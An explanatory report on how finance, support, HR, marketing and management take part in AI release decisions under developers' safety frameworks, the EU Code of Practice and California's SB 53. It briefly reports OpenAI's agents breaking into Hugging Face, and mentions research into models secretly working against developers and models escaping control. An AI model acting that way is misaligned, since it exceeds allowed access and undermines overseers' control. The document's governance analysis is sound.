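# How finance, customer support, HR, marketing and senior management take part in AI risk decisions at developer companies

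## What people outside engineering know and decide

An AI developer is a company that builds AI systems, whether it trains the underlying model itself or builds a product on another firm's model. Engineers and researchers at the company test how a system behaves before release, and usually afterwards too. They check whether it gives dangerous instructions, invents facts, treats some groups of users worse than others, or answers badly when someone is in distress. A safety outcome is anything this work establishes about the system, such as a test result, an incident, a pattern of harm to users, or a failed safeguard.

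Senior managers and staff in business functions, meaning the departments outside research and engineering, make many of the decisions that follow from a safety outcome, though they took no part in the testing. Guidance on AI risk covers these departments unevenly. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of who does which task in the life of an AI system, assigns governance and oversight to management, senior leadership and the board. It does not name customer support, marketing or human resources (HR), and it mentions people with financial authority mainly as funders or as buyers of other firms' systems.

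### What each department sees and controls

Finance staff prepare budgets and revenue forecasts, and they help decide how to divide computing power among training new models, testing and serving customers. They know what a one-month delay costs, but they may not understand why testers want one unless someone explains it.

Customer support staff read complaints, often before anyone else at the company knows that something went wrong. They decide how to reply to the user, how to categorize the complaint, and whether to tell anyone else. Many companies also have trust and safety staff, who review misuse and harmful conversations on a live product. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do "responsible AI" work, the usual industry name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. It found that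 these practitioners increasingly work with customer support and trust and safety staff to bring user reports into formal audits. But companies rarely design their support channels for this, so the channels provide only limited or indirect information about possible harms.

HR controls hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the terms on which people leave, including what former employees may say in public. It also hears grievances. Its pay schemes can affect safety work even when they don't mention it. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, said that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them to stop reporting accidents. She was speaking of workplaces in general, but the problem is no less likely at a software company.

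Marketing and communications staff write the company's public claims, decide what customers are told the product is for, and answer journalists' questions. Lawyers advise on what the company must disclose and what it may safely promise. The three lines model separates those who run an activity, those who advise and challenge them, and independent auditors. Legal staff and risk managers belong to the second group, though Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that the risk teams at most big technology companies dealt mainly with business risks.

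Senior managers set launch dates and priorities, and they usually give the final approval. The board of directors supervises them, but it depends heavily on the information they choose to give it. The nonprofit EqualAI (2026), in a playbook for company boards in general, advises directors to make sure the company has adequate processes to identify, escalate and mitigate AI risks.

### Being informed, being consulted and deciding

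Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. Before a release, people usually do this at the launch review, the internal check that a model or product has to pass. A finding is launch-blocking if it stops the release until someone resolves it.

Departments can take part in AI risk decisions in three ways. They can be informed of the result, be consulted while their view can still change the decision, or have the power to approve or block it. A support manager who receives the test report an hour before launch has only been informed, even if the invitation said "consultation". A department's role can also vary with the question. Marketing may decide the wording of an advertisement, give an opinion on the launch date, and simply receive the test results.

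NIST recommends that companies write down roles and lines of communication for AI risk and define how staff escalate concerns. It also recommends that senior leaders stay aware of the risks and declare how much risk they will tolerate. NIST describes the suggestions in its playbook as voluntary and is revising the framework behind them.

### The case for involvement

*Business staff have evidence that engineers lack.* Support agents read about failures that users run into and testers didn't think to look for. A salesperson may learn that a customer wants the product for a purpose nobody planned. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) suggested adding external-facing teams to the group that identifies a system's possible uses and misuses, because such teams can pick up concerns early. They wanted marketing and sales staff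 only to identify further beneficial uses. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which draws on that guidance, lists marketing and sales, along with legal, operations and security, among the teams that should look for misuse and abuse as well.

People who have evidence about a risk may lack the authority to get others to act on it. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users, had less authority than others on their team, and had to compromise on practices they thought important. This is one anecdote about data scientists, but a support agent would probably find it even harder to get evidence acted on.

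*Their ordinary decisions change the risk.* Cutting the testing budget, tying a bonus to growth in usage or advertising a product for a new purpose affects how many people encounter a failure or how soon the company notices it, even though none of these looks like a safety decision. NIST describes a typical risk score as the likelihood of an impact multiplied by its size. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one medical question in 10,000, and users ask it 100,000 such questions a week. The company should expect about ten harmful answers a week. If a marketing campaign presents the chatbot as a health adviser and the number of questions doubles, the company should expect about twenty, although the model and the error rate measured in testing have not changed.

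*People cannot answer for the company if they are uninformed.* *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes a "many hands" problem. Engineers may see themselves as responsible for the quality and safety of a particular product, while managers may focus on producing good products and revenue. The engineers may then expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to deal with the wider effects, but the specialists hired to do this may have no real say. Part of the problem is then nobody's responsibility. Neither the chief executive who approves a product nor the spokesperson who tells the press it is safe can vouch for its safety without knowing the test results. Yet managers also have an incentive to avoid seeing findings, because they can later say truthfully that they never saw them.

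These claims support different degrees of involvement. If support staff hold evidence, the company should consult them. If a marketing campaign changes the risk, the people planning it need to know the relevant finding. Whoever decides needs the facts to be accountable for the decision. A case for giving marketing or finance a veto over a release would need further argument.

### Objections

Non-specialists may misread results. A figure such as "98 per cent safe" means little without knowing what the testers tried and how often, and a manager may be more reassured or more alarmed by it than they should be. Deng and colleagues report that technical staff often lack training in presenting results to business managers, designers and compliance staff. But specialists misread results too. The same review covers a study in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained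 away suspicious behaviour by their models. The risk of misreading is therefore a reason to explain results better at least as much as a reason to share them with fewer people. Some companies have tried to hire people with the skills to do this. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023), which draws on 79 job postings and interviews with 14 practitioners, lists business acumen and stakeholder engagement among the skills of a responsible AI manager.

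More reviewers also slow decisions, because each person who can block one needs time to review it and has questions to be answered. The delay can do harm if users stay on a faulty version while a fix waits for approval. This seems a strong reason to keep the number of deciders small, but it is a much weaker reason not to send a department a short notice of what the testers found.

It is reasonable to worry that commercial staff will press for launch. Deng and colleagues found that people who argue for responsible AI work frequently meet resistance from leadership when the work costs money or delays a release. Bringing the sales team into a launch review adds to that resistance. NIST suggests that companies adopt policies to counteract market incentives and separate the management of testing from the management of development. But keeping finance and sales out of the review would not remove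 the pressure to launch, because the executive who approves the release has revenue targets too. If the commercial argument is made inside the review, someone may at least record and answer it.

Even informing people widely raises the risk of leaks. A test report may contain the exact wording that defeats a safeguard, or reveal an unreleased product, and more readers mean more ways for a copy to reach a competitor, a journalist or an attacker. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* addresses a similar problem with outsiders. It recommends giving all audiences as much information about risks and incidents as reasonably possible, and refers to further guidance on how to do so without telling adversaries too much. Inside a company, the equivalent would be to give a support agent the symptoms and leave out the exact wording. But a summary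 without the detail is easier to misread, so this precaution against leaks strengthens the first objection.

### An invented example: safeguards in long conversations

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot. In three weeks it plans to release a version that remembers earlier exchanges and so encourages longer conversations. The testers write scripts in which a user mentions wanting to hurt himself. The chatbot should drop the previous subject, respond with care and give the details of a helpline. It does so 99 times out of 100 in short conversations but 85 times out of 100 after 150 messages, and the testers do not yet know why.

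About 5 per cent of conversations on the live product run that long. If the subject comes up equally often in long and short ones, the overall success rate is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 85, or 98.3 per cent. That average obscures the fact that long conversations produce about 44 per cent of the failures. If people in distress tend to talk for longer, the true share is higher. The testers propose delaying six weeks for retraining, adding a second model to check long conversations, or limiting conversation length.

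If finance staff are told about the remedies, they can compare the costs. The second model needs computing power for as long as the product runs, while the delay moves revenue into a later quarter. Finance can include either in the forecast before anyone outside the company relies on it. If nobody tells them, they will base the forecast on the original date and rising usage, and the testers' later request for computing power will go over budget.

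Customer support is already receiving complaints about the current version. Agents who know of the finding ask how long the conversation was, mark the complaint accordingly and send it to trust and safety the same day. Other agents treat each complaint as an isolated bad answer and send the standard advice to start a new chat. The advice works because a new chat is short, so the agent closes the complaint and the company loses the evidence that would have confirmed the test results.

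HR has a part in this because the product team's bonus depends on the average length of a conversation. The company is therefore paying people to prolong conversations, and the safeguard is weakest in long ones. An HR department that knows this can propose a different measure, and can help to hire someone with clinical experience. It can also respond better to disputes. If a tester keeps objecting to the launch date and her manager complains that she is difficult to work with, HR staff who know about the 85 per cent will ask what she is objecting to, instead of treating the complaint as only a matter of performance.

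The marketing team has written a campaign around a companion that will talk all night. If they know how the safeguards perform in long conversations, they remove that promise, and communications staff prepare an accurate answer about such conversations. Otherwise, the campaign attracts the users most likely to have them, and the spokesperson repeats the summary's claim to a reporter that the safeguards work 98 per cent of the time.

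Senior managers decide whether to approve the release. If they saw only the average, they would probably approve it, and it would be hard to call that reckless. With both rates side by side, they can delay, pay for the second model, limit the length of conversations, or launch as planned and accept the risk. They can still launch as planned however well the testers explain the finding, unless the company's rules block a launch after such a result. A tester who thinks the choice is wrong can escalate to the board, if a route exists. The board can overrule the managers only if someone puts the finding on its agenda.

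## Who decides on a release under developers' own rules

In the invented example, managers could launch the chatbot despite the test results unless the company's rules prohibited it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually include such rules in a safety framework. This is a published policy on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. Some laws now require a framework, but each company writes its own and can revise it.

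These frameworks deal mainly with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also covers smaller harms, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) focuses on existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

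The example chatbot that sometimes failed people in distress would probably fall outside all three, because each conversation counts as a separate incident, however many there are. Both companies address smaller harms in other ways: Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and OpenAI to a broader set of safety measures. But none of these documents sets out who approves a launch after a bad test result of that kind. This matters particularly for customer support, because most of what support staff know concerns everyday harm.

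### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a document called a Risk Report to decide on releases. Its specialists assess the risks and draft the report, which covers test results, safeguards and the remaining risk. Colleagues then comment on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

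So the board normally learns of a decision after the executives have made it. The policy gives the board no explicit power to reverse the decision, although a board can ordinarily overrule a chief executive.

This order has one exception. Anthropic might argue that its models add little danger because competitors' models already create most of it, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Requiring more approval here seems sensible, because a company that wants to launch has a reason to favor the argument.

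Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can release several models in between. If it judges a new public model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions, but the policy requires the round of comments and the notice to the board only for Risk Reports. A director could therefore receive the full file on earlier models but learn of a new release some other way, or only after it happened. The Trust is better placed to stay informed, because Anthropic promises to brief it regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

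Anthropic shares a minimally redacted version of the final report with all employees who have regular security clearance, including those outside research. Accountants and copywriters, for example, can read it only after the executives have approved it, and must then work out what a long technical document means for a budget or an advertisement. The company also asks for "comprehensive internal feedback" on the draft, but does not state which departments it asks.

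The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, and checks whether the safety work has enough resources. The officer's review of these commercial decisions doesn't give finance or sales staff a part in decisions about safety.

### What changed at Anthropic in 2026

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied releases to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic could release a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. If the company could not introduce those safeguards at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means in the meantime. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold therefore blocked its release until the company had addressed the risk.

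Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this arrangement. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also promises a delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause.

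Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace. Critics object that the new version removes the promise people most relied on. Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints included in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the newsletter writer thezvi, described it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be sound, but a test result that once stopped a launch may now lead only to a discussion.

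The rewritten rules make launches harder for other departments to predict. Under the old rule, a finance manager who heard that a model had crossed a threshold could expect the release to wait for safeguards. Now the release depends more on whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must explain that judgement in the Risk Report, so the manager can read the reasons afterwards.

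Anthropic amended the policy four more times in less than five months. In April it strengthened outside supervision by giving the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. In July it reduced what most employees can see by promising the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

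### OpenAI

Before OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, deploys a model covered by its Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The framework does not name the department that writes the report. The report goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached a dangerous level of capability, or ask for a deeper investigation, for instance by outside experts.

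If the model has reached such a level, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which explains the ways serious harm could occur, what would prevent it, how well those measures work and what risk is left. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

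OpenAI states that leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot delay a launch by failing to reach a view. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions required of the group. A member who disagrees with the chief executive might not be reappointed, which gives members a reason to hold back but does not prove that they do.

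OpenAI's board has more explicit powers than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become independent, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer on it. The same article noted that the framework did not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI calls the group "cross-functional", but without a list of names or departments, outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a lawyer or a finance manager, or only people from different research teams.

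OpenAI's board is also supposed to apply a different standard from an ordinary company's. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms when they let OpenAI restructure that require directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director reviewing a launch should therefore disregard the revenue the company would lose by delaying it. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether directors do this, because a board can nearly always connect revenue to the mission.

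Two rules in OpenAI's framework restrict the chief executive. A model at the level OpenAI calls High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the next level, Critical, needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. But the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more protective than the other developer. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not require board approval to rely on a competitor's conduct in this way.

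The framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company was reported to be rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The *Financial Times* wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the assessments, in July, but OpenAI maintained that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

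By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before employees can use a research model and another before the model reaches the public. It said the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the judgements made in these reviews. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment that the framework covers. The newer wording is less strict, though it may only be an imprecise summary.

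OpenAI has also moved part of the decision earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. If a marketing or finance team first hears of a problem at the launch review, that may be months after others decided to continue training.

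### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

In the frameworks they published in February 2025, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also left the decision to senior people. Under Microsoft's framework, staff sent the test results and a written recommendation to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, and these officers or their delegates made the final decision. Under Google DeepMind's, if a model came close to a dangerous capability, the company sent its plans for that model to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework.

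### Where the other departments appear

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about each department's part in four steps. "Not named" means the company's document gives the department no role in that step.

| Company and step | Finance | Customer support | HR | Marketing | Legal | Senior management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: approving a Risk Report | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named | decides |
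| Anthropic: circulating the approved report | informed | informed | informed | informed | informed | informed |
| OpenAI: approving a release under the Preparedness Framework | not named | not named | not named | not named | not named | decides |
| OpenAI: revising the Frontier Governance Framework | not named | not named | not named | not named | decides | consulted |

The second row reflects Anthropic's rule that all employees with regular clearance receive the report. That rule does not list departments either. OpenAI employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. This right is weaker than automatic circulation, because someone in customer support has to know that a model is under review before asking for the summary.

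OpenAI's legal department has the clearest role of any department. The General Counsel, the Chief Compliance Officer and executive leadership are among those who can propose changes to the company's Frontier Governance Framework. Legal staff run the process and determine which changes are necessary. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that supervises AI risk for EU purposes. The company also promises continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk work follows the framework. But OpenAI does not give its lawyers a vote on whether to approve a particular model.

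Customer support has an indirect role. OpenAI lists support tickets among the ways it may detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, employee reports and questions from regulators or the press. Under its incident plan, staff then judge how serious the event is and notify the "appropriate internal teams", so evidence from support can reach the people who investigate. The framework does not commit OpenAI to telling the agent who passed on the complaint what the outcome was, though the agent would need to know this to answer the next user correctly.

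HR has work to do under Anthropic's policy, although the policy never mentions HR. The company promises to protect staff who report violations, so someone has to handle those cases. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, so someone has to write contracts that comply.

A department that the published rules don't mention may still take part in practice. OpenAI can't announce a model without communications staff, so they must know the launch date. They may also be fully briefed on the tests under a procedure the company has not published. An outsider can conclude only that the company has made no public promise to brief them, and that it could stop any such briefings without breaking its published rules.

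Companies also answer questions about how they manage AI risk under the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative, and the OECD publishes the answers. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, tried to make its GPT-4o model misbehave before launch. It also says that third-party tests feed into its model review. But these testers were outside specialists, and their involvement does not show that finance, support or marketing staff took part in the review.

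### Three lines and internal audit

Large companies in other industries have long used the three lines model so that managers are not the only judges of their own risks. In Schuett's version for AI companies, research and product teams form the first line, and specialists in areas such as risk, law and compliance form the second line and challenge the first. Internal auditors form the third line and report directly to the board, so that senior managers cannot filter the auditors' findings.

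In OpenAI's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group comes closest to a second line of defense. It reviews other people's work and makes recommendations, but someone else decides. Its weakness is that it depends on the leaders it advises.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has typical second-line duties, such as supervising the policy and handling reported violations, but also approves releases together with the chief executive. This makes it difficult for the officer to challenge release decisions. The policy partly addresses this problem by letting staff send reports to at least one executive who is not under the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

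Neither company's framework describes an internal audit department that examines model safety and reports to the board. Anthropic regularly reviews its own implementation and commissions an outside check about once a year. The outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not the substance of its decisions. For example, the reviewer could confirm that the chief executive received the internal comments on a Risk Report without assessing whether it was reasonable to disregard them. OpenAI plans a yearly assessment of its Frontier Governance Framework and has independent auditors test its security controls. These checks are useful, but the legal department helps decide when the framework needs an assessment, and a security audit covers matters such as who can copy a model.

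In a later article, Schuett argued that frontier developers need an internal audit department. Auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognize a bad practice.

In the invented chatbot example, an auditor who compared the test log with the managers' summary could notice that the summary's average hid the lower success rate in long conversations, and tell the board. The auditor wouldn't need great technical skill, but would need access to both documents and would have to report to someone who isn't waiting for the launch.

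Siméon Campos and co-authors include a similar division of work in a broader risk framework for frontier developers. Its first three parts cover identifying, analysing and treating risks. Under the fourth, governance, each risk should have an owner, someone should be able to challenge that owner, and auditors and the board should supervise both. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) draws on this work to assess the published frameworks of twelve companies. It applies 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and governance is one of its four dimensions.

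Such a comparison is useful for finding promises a company has not made. It is a limited measure of how decisions are made, because a company gets credit for describing a committee even if the committee never changes a launch. The approach borrowed from aviation is also an imperfect fit, because an airline's auditors can check its maintenance against detailed standards that many operators share, while a frontier developer's auditors may have to judge a test that the developer's researchers designed a month earlier.

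### What independence adds and costs

The main benefit of an independent reviewer is that someone who loses nothing if the launch is delayed sees the evidence. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is two person-years of work for one of the four assessments. They will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anybody would notice. OpenAI will give the assessors some of the internal resources its researchers use, which may include unreleased models, source code, training data and the chance to question staff.

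The agreement also restricts what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish a finding that rests on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The assessors should still learn far more than they could from a published report. They will concentrate on training and use inside the company, so their work gives them no say in public releases.

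Outside review can also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends a Risk Report to its outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. The executives have normally decided by the time the comments arrive. The company hopes to get outside reviews before it decides, and may require this later. For now, a critical review could lead it to withdraw a model or be more careful with the next one, but the marketing department will already have told customers what the model does.

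Such a review is also rarely compulsory. Anthropic must hold one only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. The Trust can now request a review earlier, and this power may matter more than the rule.

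Suitable reviewers are scarce too. Anthropic wants people who understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead and who have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationship with anyone there. Their organizations also must not depend entirely on AI companies for income. The people who know frontier models best tend to have worked for the developers or to want jobs with them. Anthropic admits that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for this kind of review and calls its plan an experiment.

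Acting on a finding also costs money. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. A finance department that learns of such costs only when the bill arrives will probably blame the reviewers. If it hears earlier what the safeguard is for, it can plan for the cost and perhaps help find a cheaper solution.

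A small company can't copy all this. In a staff of 30, two full-time auditors would be one employee in fifteen, and they would soon run out of work. Anthropic suggests that any industry-wide rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A small firm that builds on another company's model may have little reason to test whether the model helps with biological weapons, since the supplier should have done so. It still has good reason to check how its own product treats people in distress.

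A small company without an audit department could still let someone outside the product team see the full test results and speak to a board member without asking the chief executive first. A lawyer or the head of customer support could do this part time, provided the product team does not set that person's bonus. Once a year the company could also pay an outsider to compare a few launch decisions with the test results behind them. This arrangement is much weaker than an audit department, because a part-time checker may lack the skill to question the tests and everyone in a company of 30 would know who had complained.

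A company that releases changes every week cannot hold a long inquiry for each one. Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, with deeper investigations when the results call for them. Teams can also reuse safeguards that the company has already examined. It is harder to recognize which small changes need a new review. OpenAI includes changes in how people can use an existing model, such as significant new features, if they make the earlier reports out of date. Under a similar rule for everyday harm, the memory feature in the invented example would get a review even if the underlying model stayed the same. A small company could extend the rule to new advertising claims, so that the marketing team would have to send one message to whoever runs the tests before promoting its chatbot as a health adviser.

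## What laws and codes require managers and staff to be told

Laws are harder for a company to avoid than its own safety framework, which it can revise. The laws that now apply to frontier developers mostly cover what a company must tell governments and the public, but some also affect who inside the company is told about a risk. The effect of such a rule depends on whether it requires the company to inform someone or to act. A company that must send its directors a quarterly report has complied once they receive it, even if they never read it. Reporting is not enough if the law requires the company to fix a fault.

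### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They expected the systemic-risk rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

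The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. A company that refuses to sign can show by other means that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model. In August 2025, the European Commission's (2025) public list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

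Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code suggests an arrangement that resembles the three lines model. The executives who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates, and can delegate parts of that job to the managers below them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their risk management, and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the procedures are adequate and reports to a board committee, which oversees the arrangement. Smaller companies can give the committee's job to a single director.

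A company can presume that it complies if it follows this model as far as its risks require. It may also choose another structure, and the Code mentions internal auditors only "if available". Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore still comply, although their frameworks describe no internal audit department for model safety. The rule separating monitoring from product development is stricter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps approve releases, and so would satisfy this rule only if approving a product does not count as being responsible for developing it.

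The Code also requires signatories to give responsibilities to "relevant operational teams", but doesn't list them. A company could reasonably include trust and safety staff, and perhaps customer support, but it could also leave out both and still argue that it complied.

People responsible for systemic risk need resources, and management must oversee how the company allocates them. Under the Code, these resources include access to information, as well as staff, money and computing power. A risk officer with a generous budget but no access to the test logs therefore lacks a resource the company must provide. Finance staff are entitled to these resources only if the company gives them responsibility for systemic risk.

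The Code also requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture among all staff. Its examples include leaders who explain the safety framework clearly to staff, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Staff should be able to challenge decisions, and the company should act properly on their internal reports. It should also remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year. Anonymous surveys should find that staff understand the framework, know where to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.

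Much of this work would fall to HR. The survey is especially useful because it could show that accountants have never heard of the framework meant to protect the company. But these are only examples of a healthy culture, and a company that runs no survey can point to other evidence. Some developers have more basic gaps. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' published rules with the Code and could not find a safety framework for three of them. For another, it could not tell who was on the leadership team that decides on releases.

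The examples also include not retaliating against anyone who, with reasonable grounds, gives the authorities information about systemic risk that they learned through their work for the company. This covers copywriters as well as researchers. EU whistleblower law applies separately. The experts who led the drafting considered the existing legal protections limited and urged the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to open its own whistleblower channel.

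Customer support matters most for the Code's rules on serious incidents. If a signatory's model led to someone's death, directly or indirectly, the company must report it to the AI Office within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. For serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, the limit is 15 days. These rules also apply if the company has good reason to suspect the connection. They could therefore cover the invented chatbot that failed people in distress, if its maker also supplied a model with systemic risk.

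A support agent who opens an email from a user's family may be the first person at the company to learn of a death. The Code does not settle whether the company becomes aware when the agent reads the email or only when the agent tells someone more senior. A cautious company would assume the earlier date and train its agents to forward such messages at once.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single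 incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same scale. Under the statute, the model must also have contributed in certain ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding on a release, and what internal governance ensures that people follow the procedures. The company chooses who takes part, but if it commits in the framework to having a committee review a model and managers skip that review, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company can remove the committee from the framework if it publishes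 the change and a justification within 30 days.

The law also requires a large developer to provide an internal channel for certain employees to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken.

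At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. The statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, although an article in the National Law Review describes this material as summaries. A summary by the managers whom a report criticizes could leave out the detail that made the report alarming.

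If an employee uses the channel the day after the directors receive their quarterly papers, the directors may not see her report for almost three months. The chatbot in the invented example was three weeks from release, so it could launch before they saw a report about it. A company can forward urgent reports sooner, but the law does not require it to. This rule also does not require a director who reads a report to answer it or delay anything.

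Marketing and communications staff also need to know that the law bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

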